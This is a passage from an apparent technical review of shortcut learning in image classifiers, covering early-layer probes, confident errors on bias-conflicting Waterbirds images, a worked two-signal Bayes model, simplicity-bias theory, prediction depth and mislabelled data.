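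Other methods use an example's position among the activations of its class. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) trains a network that exaggerates the bias and fits an outlier detector to the correctly classified images of each class. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) measures each example's distance from the class average. Neither method needs group labels for this step, but both assume that bias-conflicting examples are a small minority.

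In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) train a network with increasing emphasis on the examples that are already easy for it, then cluster the examples by their loss curves over the whole of training. A new network trained on a tenth of the Waterbirds images, chosen using these clusters, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for one trained on all the images.

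They also tested simpler scores, and the results show that a rule for choosing examples can work very well on Waterbirds and fail elsewhere. One score, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the true label, so a confident error scores high. Training on the tenth of the images with the highest scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth. On two other image benchmarks it did much worse than random selection, with 35.2% against 66.0% on MetaShift and 28.5% against 51.1% on UrbanCars. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the highest-scoring tenth left out the bias-conflicting images or included too many of them.

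The signal may not have to come from early training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, fully trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. Presumably the network classifies the bias-aligned images with one robust rule but has memorised the others by their details, which blurring destroys. The test flagged 71% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7% and 4% of the two bias-aligned groups. The experiment covers one dataset and one training run.

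Kumar counts both bias-conflicting groups together, which allows a rough comparison on Waterbirds:

| Signal | Images flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer errors after one epoch (Tiwari and colleagues), if the 10–20% covers both groups | 1,200–2,400 | about 100% | 10–20% |
| Final-output errors (Liu and colleagues) | about 257 | 49% | 46% |
| Predictions that change under blur (Kumar) | 462 | 70% | 37% |

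Each row is one point on a trade-off between recall and precision, so the table doesn't show which signal is better. If filtering by margin cut the early-layer list to 462 images without losing more than 30% of the bias-conflicting ones, early readouts would match or beat the blur test, but nobody has published how many would be lost.

### Unknown shortcuts and replication

All these measurements use benchmarks whose shortcut the experimenters knew in advance. Yang, Gan, Dziugaite and Mirzasoleiman came closer to the test's practical use by studying Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes and had no known shortcut. They clustered a network's outputs during the first epochs of training and saw that it confused many frogs with insects and associated green leaves with the insect class. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that their clusters had identified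 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for the errors used in *Just Train Twice*. This supports the idea that early signals can expose a shortcut nobody was looking for, but the signal came from the network's outputs early in training, not from a probe on an early layer.

The diagnostic experiment used only two image datasets, one small type of network and one point in training, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Boland and colleagues compared the confidence of probes in networks trained with and without artificial shortcuts in chest X-rays, but that comparison doesn't measure which images the probes get wrong. Fasth and Singh (2025) came closest to replicating the experiment in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*. They adapted the distillation method for the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, with a linear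 readout on the third of six layers, and found margins generally lower than those in the original paper. They didn't measure recall of the minority groups. They also replaced the margin with entropy, which is highest when a readout is unsure, so their version gives the most weight to uncertain examples instead of confident errors.

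## Why are these errors so frequent and so confident?

Even a probe that makes the best possible use of a layer's information can misclassify nearly every bias-conflicting example with high confidence. This happens when the layer carries a clear signal of the shortcut and only a weak signal of the core feature. A small calculation shows how, and several theories of how networks learn suggest that early layers have this imbalance.

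### A model with two signals

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. It has two equally common classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a layer that provides two numbers about each example:

- The shortcut *s* is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of examples.
- The core signal *c* is normally distributed with variance 1, around +μ for positive examples and around −μ for negative ones.

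Within each class, the two numbers vary independently. The constant μ describes how readable the core feature is at that layer. A classifier that used only *c* would be right 69% of the time with μ = 0.5 and 98% of the time with μ = 2.

The best prediction follows from Bayes' rule. Its log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's, are the sum of what each signal contributes. A shortcut value of +1 is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common among positive examples as among negative ones, so it contributes ln 19 = 2.94, and a value of −1 contributes −2.94. For the core signal, the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is [(*c* + μ)² − (*c* − μ)²]/2 = 2μ*c*. Together:

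log-odds = 2.94*s* + 2μ*c*.

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it exactly. No other classifier given only *s* and *c* makes fewer errors on average.

At an early layer, where μ = 0.5, the average core signal of a positive example adds 0.5 to the log-odds. If the example is bias-conflicting, the total is −2.94 + 0.5 = −2.44. The probe then gives the wrong class a probability of 0.92, a margin of 0.84. It classifies the example correctly only if the core signal exceeds 2.94, which is 2.44 standard deviations above average. That happens 0.7% of the time, so the error rate on such examples is 99%.

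If the example is bias-aligned, the average total is 2.94 + 0.5 = 3.44. The probe is wrong only if the core signal falls below −2.94, which happens about three times in 10,000. In those cases, the core signal has usually only just cancelled the shortcut, and the margin is about 0.13.

At a late layer with μ = 2, the core signal contributes 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The average total for a bias-conflicting example is then 5.06, which is on the correct side, and the error rate falls to about 10%. The table gives the results for both layers. A "typical margin" is the margin at the average log-odds of a group's errors.

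| | Early layer (μ = 0.5) | Late layer (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, bias-conflicting | 99% | 10% |
| Typical margin of those errors | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Error rate, bias-aligned | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Typical margin of those errors | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Share of all errors that are bias-conflicting | 99.5% | 64% |

The asymmetry arises because the two kinds of error have different causes. On a bias-conflicting example, the stronger signal points to the wrong class, so the probe normally errs, and the weaker core signal does little to reduce its confidence. An error on a bias-aligned example requires an exceptionally misleading core signal, because the stronger signal is right. In the late layer, the probe gives the core signal more weight, so it makes more errors on bias-aligned examples than in the early layer, and with wider margins. The gap between the typical margins of the two kinds of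 error shrinks from 0.71 to 0.20. Tiwari and colleagues also measured a larger gap in earlier layers.

Frequent errors don't show that the layer lacks information about the core feature. When 2μ² = 2.94, or μ = 1.21, the best readout gets half of the bias-conflicting examples wrong, even though the core signal alone would give 89% accuracy.

The derivation concerns only the probe and the information at one layer, so the numbers would be the same whether later layers discarded the shortcut or the core feature.

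### Why real probes raise more false alarms

In the model, 99.5% of the early errors are bias-conflicting, while Tiwari and colleagues report a precision of only 10–20%. The difference probably arises mainly because the model's probe always reads the shortcut correctly. A real network's early layers may not represent the background clearly, since some lakes look like meadows after a few layers of processing and some forests have large patches of blue sky.

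Suppose the probe misclassifies the background in 10% of images, regardless of the bird. The predicted background then matches the label only 86% of the time, so its contribution to the log-odds drops from 2.94 to 1.82. With μ = 0.5, the error rate is 82% on bias-conflicting examples and 10% on bias-aligned ones, which lowers precision to 30%. If the probe misclassifies 15% of backgrounds, precision falls to 21% and recall to 72%.

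Whether a margin threshold can remove these false alarms depends on how the probe misreads the background. If the layer represents a particular lake exactly as it would a meadow, a waterbird on that lake produces as confident an error as a waterbird on a real meadow, and no threshold can separate the two. But misread backgrounds are more likely to be ambiguous. If the layer's reading of the background is graded, with normally distributed noise that puts 10% of readings on the wrong side of the dividing line, correctly read backgrounds lie about three times as far from the line on average as misread ones. The false alarms then tend to have smaller margins, as Tiwari and colleagues observed.

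### Why would the shortcut be the stronger signal early on?

The model assumes that the core feature is hard to read at an early layer and the shortcut is easy to read. Tiwari and colleagues justify this on the grounds that networks typically learn simple features in early layers and spread them through the later ones. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) explicitly presents the same idea as an assumption and cites earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen as support.

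Those experiments are good evidence about which features a network prefers, but only indirect evidence about depth. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and fitted linear probes to two standard image networks with random, untrained weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In both networks, a probe on the last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly.

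They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the less favoured feature became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

A second experiment tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a harder but more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained an "exclusive or", which depends on whether two digits differ. No linear classifier can extract it from the digits themselves. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the harder one. In a related run, a probe on an untrained network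 decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, but decoded the harder one only at chance.

Hermann and Lampinen fitted all these probes to upper layers, so their results don't show where in the network a feature first becomes readable. In the string task, though, the easy feature is linearly readable from the raw input, while the harder feature can become linearly readable only after at least one nonlinear step. If a shortcut resembles the easy feature and the core feature resembles the harder one, early probes will favour the shortcut. Real shortcuts need not be that simple, and some become readable only late in the network.

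### Predictivity and availability

The derivation shows that even an ideal readout relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut carries real information about the training labels. Networks often rely on it more than an ideal readout would. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this excess with a similar two-signal model in which both signals are normally distributed. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They made a feature more available by multiplying its signal by a constant, which changes nothing for an ideal classifier.

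When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in linear ones. For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues proved that linear activations produce no such bias. With the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

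This doesn't protect a linear probe, because the activations it reads come from nonlinear layers. Weight decay also biases the probe towards signals with a large spread, because it penalises large weights and the probe needs only small ones to use such signals.

Hermann and colleagues also varied the share of training images with matching backgrounds in Waterbirds, while keeping the bird 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 did much worse on birds against the wrong background than a statistically optimal classifier would. Accuracy on these images improved when the experimenters enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Size and colour therefore seem to help make the background so available. In artificial images with two coloured objects, the network likewise relied more on the object that covered more pixels.

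### How far can the preference go?

Shah and colleagues proved an extreme version of simplicity bias for a network with one hidden layer. In their setting, one input coordinate separates the classes with a single cut. A second coordinate separates them equally well but needs two cuts, because one class lies between two clusters of the other. The remaining coordinates are noise. After training, the weights on the simple coordinate were larger than those on the complex one by roughly the square root of the number of inputs, as a ratio. The weights on the complex coordinate stayed close to their random starting values.

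In experiments with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to determine the label, wide networks still used only the simple feature. Randomising all the complex features left the output scores essentially unchanged. In the two-signal model, the shortcut alone gives a margin of 0.90, and an average contradicting core signal at the early layer lowers it slightly, to 0.84. A classifier that ignored the core feature, as these networks ignored the complex ones, would keep a margin of 0.90 on every example and so stay just as confident however strongly the core feature pointed the other way.

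Networks do use the complex feature when the simple one leaves the answer open. In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, Du (2023) combined handwritten digits with photographs, pairing 1s with cars or cats and 2s with dogs or trucks. The label was always the object in the photograph, so the network didn't need the digit. When Du mixed the digits and photographs freely at test time, the network labelled 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as "car" or "cat". It still used the photograph to choose between those two labels, classifying 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. Overall accuracy was only 49%, although the network distinguished animals from vehicles 97% of the time.

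The network behaved as if it had first used the digit to narrow the options and then used the photograph to choose between them. This evidence comes from final outputs rather than early readouts, but it shows that a confident error can still contain information about the core feature. In a task with many classes, the specific wrong answer may therefore reflect both the shortcut and the object.

### Separation early in training

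Another line of theory explains why the two kinds of example separate after only a short period of training. Yang, Gan, Dziugaite and Mirzasoleiman represent each input as a core vector plus a spurious vector plus noise, and analyse a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. At first, such a network behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs, and the contribution of each feature to the output grows steadily with the number of training steps. The core feature's contribution grows in proportion to

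(length of core vector)² × (share of all examples in the class).

The spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to

(length of spurious vector)² × (share of all examples that have this feature and belong to the class − share that have it and belong to the other class).

With two equal classes and a 95% correlation, the core share is 0.5 and the spurious difference is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. If both vectors have length 1 and the noise is left out, the output grows at a rate of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for bias-aligned examples and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for bias-conflicting ones. Both outputs are on the correct side, but the first grows 19 times as fast. If the spurious vector is twice as long, its contribution quadruples to 1.8. The rates are then 2.3 and −1.3, so the network misclassifies the bias-conflicting examples.

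Bias-conflicting examples can be separated from the rest without being misclassified. Yang and colleagues cluster outputs instead of collecting errors, so their method can also find bias-conflicting examples that the network classifies correctly but with a weak output, which a list of early errors would miss.

In a second phase, the result depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its variation divided by its length. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for most examples, while the target is +1 or −1. This holds even if the core feature is more predictive. Once the spurious feature has brought the loss on most of a class close to zero, little loss remains on those examples to make the network learn the core feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, colour almost entirely determined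 a small network's output for the majority group during the first two epochs.

These results concern the whole network early in training, not a probe on an early layer. The network is close to linear in the input at that stage because it has not yet learned nonlinear functions, and an early-layer probe is close to linear because few nonlinear steps come before it. It is therefore plausible that both favour the same features, but the theorems don't prove this for the probe.

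### Shortcuts as dominant patterns in the kernel

Kernel theory explains why some features are learned faster. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In an extremely wide network, it stays nearly constant during training, so learning can be split into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. Each is learned at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ, and its remaining error after time *t* is proportional to e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate. If a shortcut has ten times the eigenvalue of a core feature, then when the shortcut's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the core feature's error is still at 63%.

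In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed a linear network trained on clustered data and proved that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the bias-aligned examples form the large clusters, so the network first learns the pattern that fits them.

The large clusters still dominate after training converges if the examples within each cluster vary enough. For clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight of a cluster's pattern in the final output is π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within each cluster. When σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data has a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% has a weight of 0.024, a ratio of 13. When σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71, a ratio of about 1.4.

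This also helps to explain why Lim and colleagues find shortcut learning in a linear network, even though Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias. Hermann and colleagues rescale a feature and assume a small variance for their proof. Lim and colleagues vary the number of examples in each cluster and argue that the variance in real data is too large to neglect.

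They also tested the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18, using a measure of how closely a set of labels matches the kernel's leading patterns. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels matched better than the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result is less surprising. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

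*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reaches a similar conclusion about speed, proving that networks learn features sooner when those features explain more of the variation in the data. In its experiments on coloured digits, random noise in the images strengthened the shortcut bias, while smaller batches, which make each training step more random, weakened it. The number of confident early errors may therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as on the dataset.

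### Is the core feature worth its cost?

A compression argument explains why a shortcut can remain attractive even when a better feature is available. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly. The rule costs the same however many examples there are, but the corrections grow with the dataset. A complex rule that predicts better therefore becomes worthwhile once the number of examples exceeds

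(extra bits for the complex rule) / (bits saved per example).

A shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label in a balanced two-class task. If a perfect core feature took 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, using it instead would shorten the total description of the feature and labels after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, this would take about 12,400 examples.

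By the same arithmetic, using the group sizes in the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background leaves about 1,170 bits of uncertainty over all 4,795 labels. Learning to recognise the birds could save at most that much, which is less than 150 bytes. Describing from scratch how waterbirds differ from landbirds would probably take more. But networks for this task usually start from weights pretrained on other photographs, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description needed for complex features because the network already contains part of it.

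To test the theory, they estimated the length of each rule from how many examples a network needs to learn it. They then trained networks on different amounts of data. The images were digits with colour as a simple shortcut and, in some experiments, a set of watermarks as a complex one. The dataset sizes at which networks switched their main feature correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. With more data, the networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit, but with still more they switched to the watermarks, which were also unreliable outside the training set. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the observed ones were gradual, probably because a network can use two features at once.

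## What does it mean when early layers agree or disagree with the final output?

A confident error by an early-layer probe doesn't prove that the network relies on a shortcut. Later layers may still reach the right answer, so interpreting the error also requires the network's final output. The table gives the possible combinations of probe prediction and final output for held-out images, meaning images not used to train the network or the probe.

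| Early probe | Final output | Explanation if a shortcut is involved | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Later layers overrode the shortcut | The image is hard and needs more processing |
| Wrong | Wrong | The network followed the shortcut to the end | The label is wrong, or the object looks like another class |
| Right | Right | The shortcut points to the true label | The image is easy |
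| Right | Wrong | A misleading feature took over in later layers | The image is ambiguous, or the probe was right by luck |

Suppose an early probe confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. If the final output is "waterbird", later layers overrode the shortcut on that image. If the network relied only on the background, its final output would also be "landbird". So on bias-conflicting images that the early probe gets wrong, more disagreement between the probe and the final output means less reliance on the shortcut.

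Early errors can be equally common whether the final output repeats them or corrects them. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, the network classified 6.7% of the worst group correctly after one pass through the data and 60.0% after full training. If an early probe misclassified that whole group both times, the final output would repeat 93% of the early errors after one pass and 40% after full training. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the error rate on bias-conflicting images fell rapidly at the final layer, so some of the early errors did not reach the output. They still regard early errors as a strong indication that the network depends on the shortcut.

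A network that corrects an early error may still be using the shortcut. In the late layer of the two-signal model, the log-odds of the true class average 10.94 for bias-aligned examples and 5.06 for bias-conflicting ones. Most predictions in both groups are right, but the shortcut still lowers the log-odds for bias-conflicting examples, so a smaller or blurrier bird could be misclassified.

With more than two classes, the early and final predictions can both be wrong and still differ. In Du's experiment, the digit 1 narrowed the options to cars and cats. If an early probe classified a dog image with a 1 as a car and the final output was "cat", the two would disagree even though the network would still be following the shortcut.

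### Correct answers from memory

On training images, the final output can be right because the network has memorised the example. The early probe may still classify a waterbird on land as a landbird, and this disagreement looks the same as it would if later layers had recognised the bird.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares training and test accuracy for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 47.8% in training and 35.7% in testing for landbirds on water, and 69.6% in training and 57.0% in testing for waterbirds on land. For the bias-aligned groups, the gap was at most 1.4 percentage points.

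They then zeroed the channels with the largest gradients. Removing two of them changed training accuracy on a bias-conflicting group by 12 points, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Removing three changed accuracy on the bias-aligned groups by at most 2.2 points. Test accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups stayed fairly stable, so these channels seem to have stored individual training images. *FairDropout* (2025) similarly reports that flipping the prediction on a training example takes fewer neurons if the example belongs to a minority group. Removing those neurons improved worst-group accuracy on test data in about 75% of cases.

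The gap can be much larger. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network classified every training image correctly, but it would probably have misclassified about 40% of the images in the group it did worst on if it hadn't trained on them.

### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every probe gives the network's final prediction. Baldock and colleagues placed nearest-neighbour probes (k = 30) on the input as well as on later layers, so a depth of zero means that every probe, including the one on the raw pixels, agrees with the output. The definition doesn't involve the true label, so an image can have a low depth whether the network's prediction is right or wrong.

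Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random 90% samples of each dataset and measured each image's depth in the networks that had not trained on it. The networks nearly always agreed on images with a low average depth, even when their answer was wrong. Predictions for images with a high average depth varied with the training sample and the random starting weights. In another experiment, with 25 networks, test images with a lower depth also tended to have a larger gap between the two highest output scores (correlation −0.70). So if a shortcut determines the answer from the early layers onwards, the resulting errors should also be confident at the output and should recur in a network retrained from a different random start.

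*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents an interactive tool that combines prediction depth with a second score, the share of an image's nearest neighbours at each layer that carry a different label. Prediction depth compares the probes with the final output, while the neighbour score compares each layer with the given label. Together they help to place an image in one of the four cases.

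### When reliance appears as early agreement

Murali and colleagues used prediction depth to look for shortcuts, and in their experiments, networks that relied on a shortcut reached their final predictions in early layers. They trained one VGG16 network on images of Japanese characters from the Kuzushiji-MNIST dataset, with a white patch whose position depended on the class, and another on the same images without the patch. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. On images without the patch, the network trained with it scored about 8%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the other scored about 98%.

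In this dataset, the patch always indicated the right label, so there were no bias-conflicting training images. A search for confident early errors would have found almost nothing, even though the network relied completely on the patch. Prediction depth can still suggest a shortcut here because it doesn't depend on errors.

Chest X-rays give a less extreme example. Murali and colleagues showed that their pneumothorax network did worse on patients without a chest drain. They also compared a dataset in which every ill patient had a drain with one in which none did. In a network of 121 layers, mean depth was 53.4 with drains and 75.3 without. Some of the drain labels are probably wrong, because they came from a second network, trained on X-rays from another dataset whose written reports mention drains.

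In a third experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell cows from birds in photographs where 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Many images had a depth of one. The network reached 97.2% accuracy in training, but 59.9% on test images with the correlation reversed. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of each combination of animal and background, the depths shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. The network trained on biased data must have used the animals to some extent, since a rule based only on the background would have scored well below 50% on the reversed images.

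A low depth is not evidence of a shortcut if the task is easy. Ordinary handwritten digits, for example, had a mean depth of only 2.2 in the same study. A low depth is more suspicious when people find the task hard. Murali and colleagues trained 121-layer networks to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 from X-rays, and the distribution of depths peaked within the first four layers. The X-rays of ill and healthy patients came from different sources, and heat maps showed that the early layers responded to regions outside the lungs.

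Comparing depths between groups of images is more informative when the shortcut is known. If a network overrides the shortcut, bias-conflicting images tend to have greater depths than bias-aligned ones, because an early probe disagrees with the final output on them. If the network follows the shortcut, both groups will have low depths.

### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Some shortcuts do no damage because the core feature is easier for the network to learn. Murali and colleagues call a shortcut harmful for a network if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training labels harder for that network to predict. Otherwise they call it benign. One measure of difficulty is mean prediction depth.

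The same feature can be harmful for one network and benign for another. Suppose every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can use the patch's position to predict the label, but a network can't do this if it processes small pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position.

To test the distinction, Murali and colleagues stacked two images, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. Each half was enough to determine which of two classes the example belonged to. They trained a ResNet-18 on each combination and then blanked out the top half. The accuracies are averages over four training runs:

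| Top half (shortcut) | Bottom half (core) | Mean depth of top / bottom | Accuracy with top blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Clothing | 6.8 / 3.9 | 99.0% |
| Digit | Clothing | 2.2 / 3.9 | 50.8% |
| Photograph | Japanese character | 6.8 / 5.0 | 98.3% |
| Digit | Japanese character | 2.2 / 5.0 | 50.5% |
| Photograph | Digit | 6.8 / 2.2 | 99.5% |
| Character with patch | Digit | 1.1 / 2.2 | 68.8% |

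The networks did almost as well without the shortcut when it was harder than the core feature, but their accuracy fell to chance when it was clearly easier. Results for the last combination varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its two halves were close in difficulty, and networks with different starting weights relied on different features.

Blanking half of an image produces an input unlike anything in the training set, so a network that combined both halves might fail on it even though it had learned something about the core feature. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar experiment by swapping the photographs at random, and they also found that networks responded only to the digit.

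In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, a workshop version of the work, Murali and colleagues use "shortcut" only for features that are easier than the core feature. Whether or not a benign shortcut is called a shortcut, it should cause few confident early errors, because the early layers can already detect the core feature.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

A wrong label can cause the same kind of early error as a shortcut. If somebody has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, an early probe will probably predict "landbird" with high confidence, and this will count as an error. In the early layer of the two-signal model, such an error has a typical margin of 0.94, because the shortcut and the core feature both point to the true class, compared with 0.84 for an error on a bias-conflicting example. Ranking errors by confidence would therefore tend to put the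 labelling mistakes first.

Baldock and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomised, and used probes to track the predictions through the layers. In early layers, the probes tended to assign the mislabelled images to their original classes. In later layers, the predictions switched to the random labels, which the network had memorised. Measured against the labels used in training, the predictions for these images go from wrong to right, as they would for a bias-conflicting training image.

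Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied several networks trained on partly random labels. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they changed about 36% of the labels. They then fitted a probe to a middle layer using the corrupted labels. The probe assigned each image to the class whose main directions of variation were closest to the image's activations. It recovered the original label of over 90% of the training images, so it must have done so for at least 70% of the images whose labels had been changed. Linear and nearest-neighbour probes had broadly similar accuracy on test images.

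Even a modest share of wrong labels can outnumber the bias-conflicting examples. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that on Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that select high-loss examples. On Waterbirds, that would mean about 480 wrong labels, compared with 240 bias-conflicting images.

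Oh and colleagues therefore select examples on which the network is uncertain, since uncertainty can be calculated without the label. This is compatible with looking for confident errors, because the two methods compare bias-conflicting examples with different groups. In the early layer of the two-signal model, bias-conflicting examples have a typical margin of 0.84, which is higher than the 0.13 typical of errors on correctly labelled bias-aligned examples but lower than the 0.94 typical of bias-aligned examples in general. A search for uncertain examples would pass over bias-aligned examples with wrong labels, since their margin is also about 0.94. In practice, selecting by uncertainty requires a network that is neither overconfident nor inclined to memorise wrong labels, and Oh and colleagues modified the training to achieve this.

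Images can also be difficult for other reasons. Baldock and colleagues distinguish four types by comparing an image's depth in networks that trained on it with its depth in networks that didn't. Their examples are CIFAR-10 images of birds:

| Type | Depth when held out | Depth in training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue background |
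| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

Early probes classify the fully ambiguous images with low confidence, so a margin threshold should remove many of them. It would not remove the birds in flight, which the network misclassifies as airplanes with high confidence. The blue background is probably a shortcut, since airplanes often appear against the sky.

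Mislabelled images are of the same type as these birds. Baldock and colleagues point out that networks process mislabelled images similarly to images that only look mislabelled. A filter that deletes suspected labelling mistakes could therefore also delete the bias-conflicting examples, which the network needs in order to learn the core feature.

### Telling wrong labels from shortcuts

Comparing training images with held-out ones can separate labelling mistakes from bias-conflicting examples, but only if the network has learned the core feature. The table shows how the early and final predictions would typically compare with the given label:

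| Image | Network trained on it | Network did not train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong |
| Bias-conflicting, network follows the shortcut | Wrong, then right (memorised) | Wrong, then wrong |
| Bias-conflicting, network has learned the core feature | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then right |

If an early layer's prediction disagrees with the label of a held-out image but the final output matches it, the label is probably right, because a network can match a wrong label that it wasn't trained on only by misclassifying the image. If the early and final predictions both disagree with the label, the label may be wrong or the network may be relying on a shortcut. Prediction depth is low in both cases, so someone has to inspect the image to tell which.

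Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks per dataset, which gave them about 25 held-out measurements of each image. Training only five networks, each leaving out a different fifth of the data, would take less compute and give every image one held-out depth and four training depths. The single held-out depth would be noisy, especially for ambiguous images, whose predictions depend strongly on the training run.

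### Right early, wrong at the end

Sometimes an early layer supports the right answer but the final output is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call this the destructive effect of "overthinking". They froze a VGG16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and attached six classifiers at points between 15% and 90% of the network's computation. Each classifier consisted of a pooling step and one linear layer.

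One network that Kaya and colleagues tested misclassified 41% of the test images. For about two fifths of these errors, at least one internal classifier had been right. The earliest classifier was right for only about 7% of the errors, or 3% of all test images. Across all their networks and datasets, an earlier classifier had been right for up to half of the errors.

Some of these correct predictions may be luck, because an image counts if any of the six classifiers is right. Luck matters little with 200 classes, but with two classes, as in Waterbirds, six independent random guesses would include at least one right answer 98% of the time. A study of Waterbirds would therefore need to choose one layer in advance. The correct internal predictions that differed from the final output also had low confidence, averaging about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

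In 46 cases, only the earliest classifier was right. One image showed a partly peeled banana that the final classifier labeled as ice cream. Heat maps suggested that the early classifier responded to the banana's overall shape and the final one to the exposed top. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up details that are irrelevant to the label.

Baldock and colleagues found that an early layer and the final output can disagree on images that are ambiguous unless the label is given. They took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description and compared the final output of a ResNet-18 with a nearest-neighbour probe on layer 4. The output classified 25% of the images correctly, and the probe 98%. However, the researchers chose the images partly by their depth in networks that had trained on their labels, which favoured images that early layers could easily connect with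 the right class. The probe would therefore not necessarily be more accurate than the output on new data.

Networks that have memorised wrong labels can also misclassify new images that probes on their hidden layers classify correctly. Ketha and Ramaswamy changed about 72% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on them. The network's final output was right on 34% of the correctly labelled test images, while probes on its later hidden layers were right on over 80%. The hidden layers still separated the digits well, even though the output had adapted to the wrong labels.

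Kaya and colleagues used disagreement between layers to flag likely errors. Their confusion score adds up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier, then rescales the sum using its mean and standard deviation on the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, the score averaged −0.29 for correct final predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% had a higher network confidence than the average correct prediction. But if a network follows a shortcut from its early layers to its output, the internal predictions agree with the wrong answer, so the confusion score will probably be low on these errors.

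A shortcut can also take effect in later layers. Kaya and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. Whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner, the network classified the image as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output. Probes on the early layers would have given little sign of the square's influence.

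## Do shortcuts always appear in the early layers?

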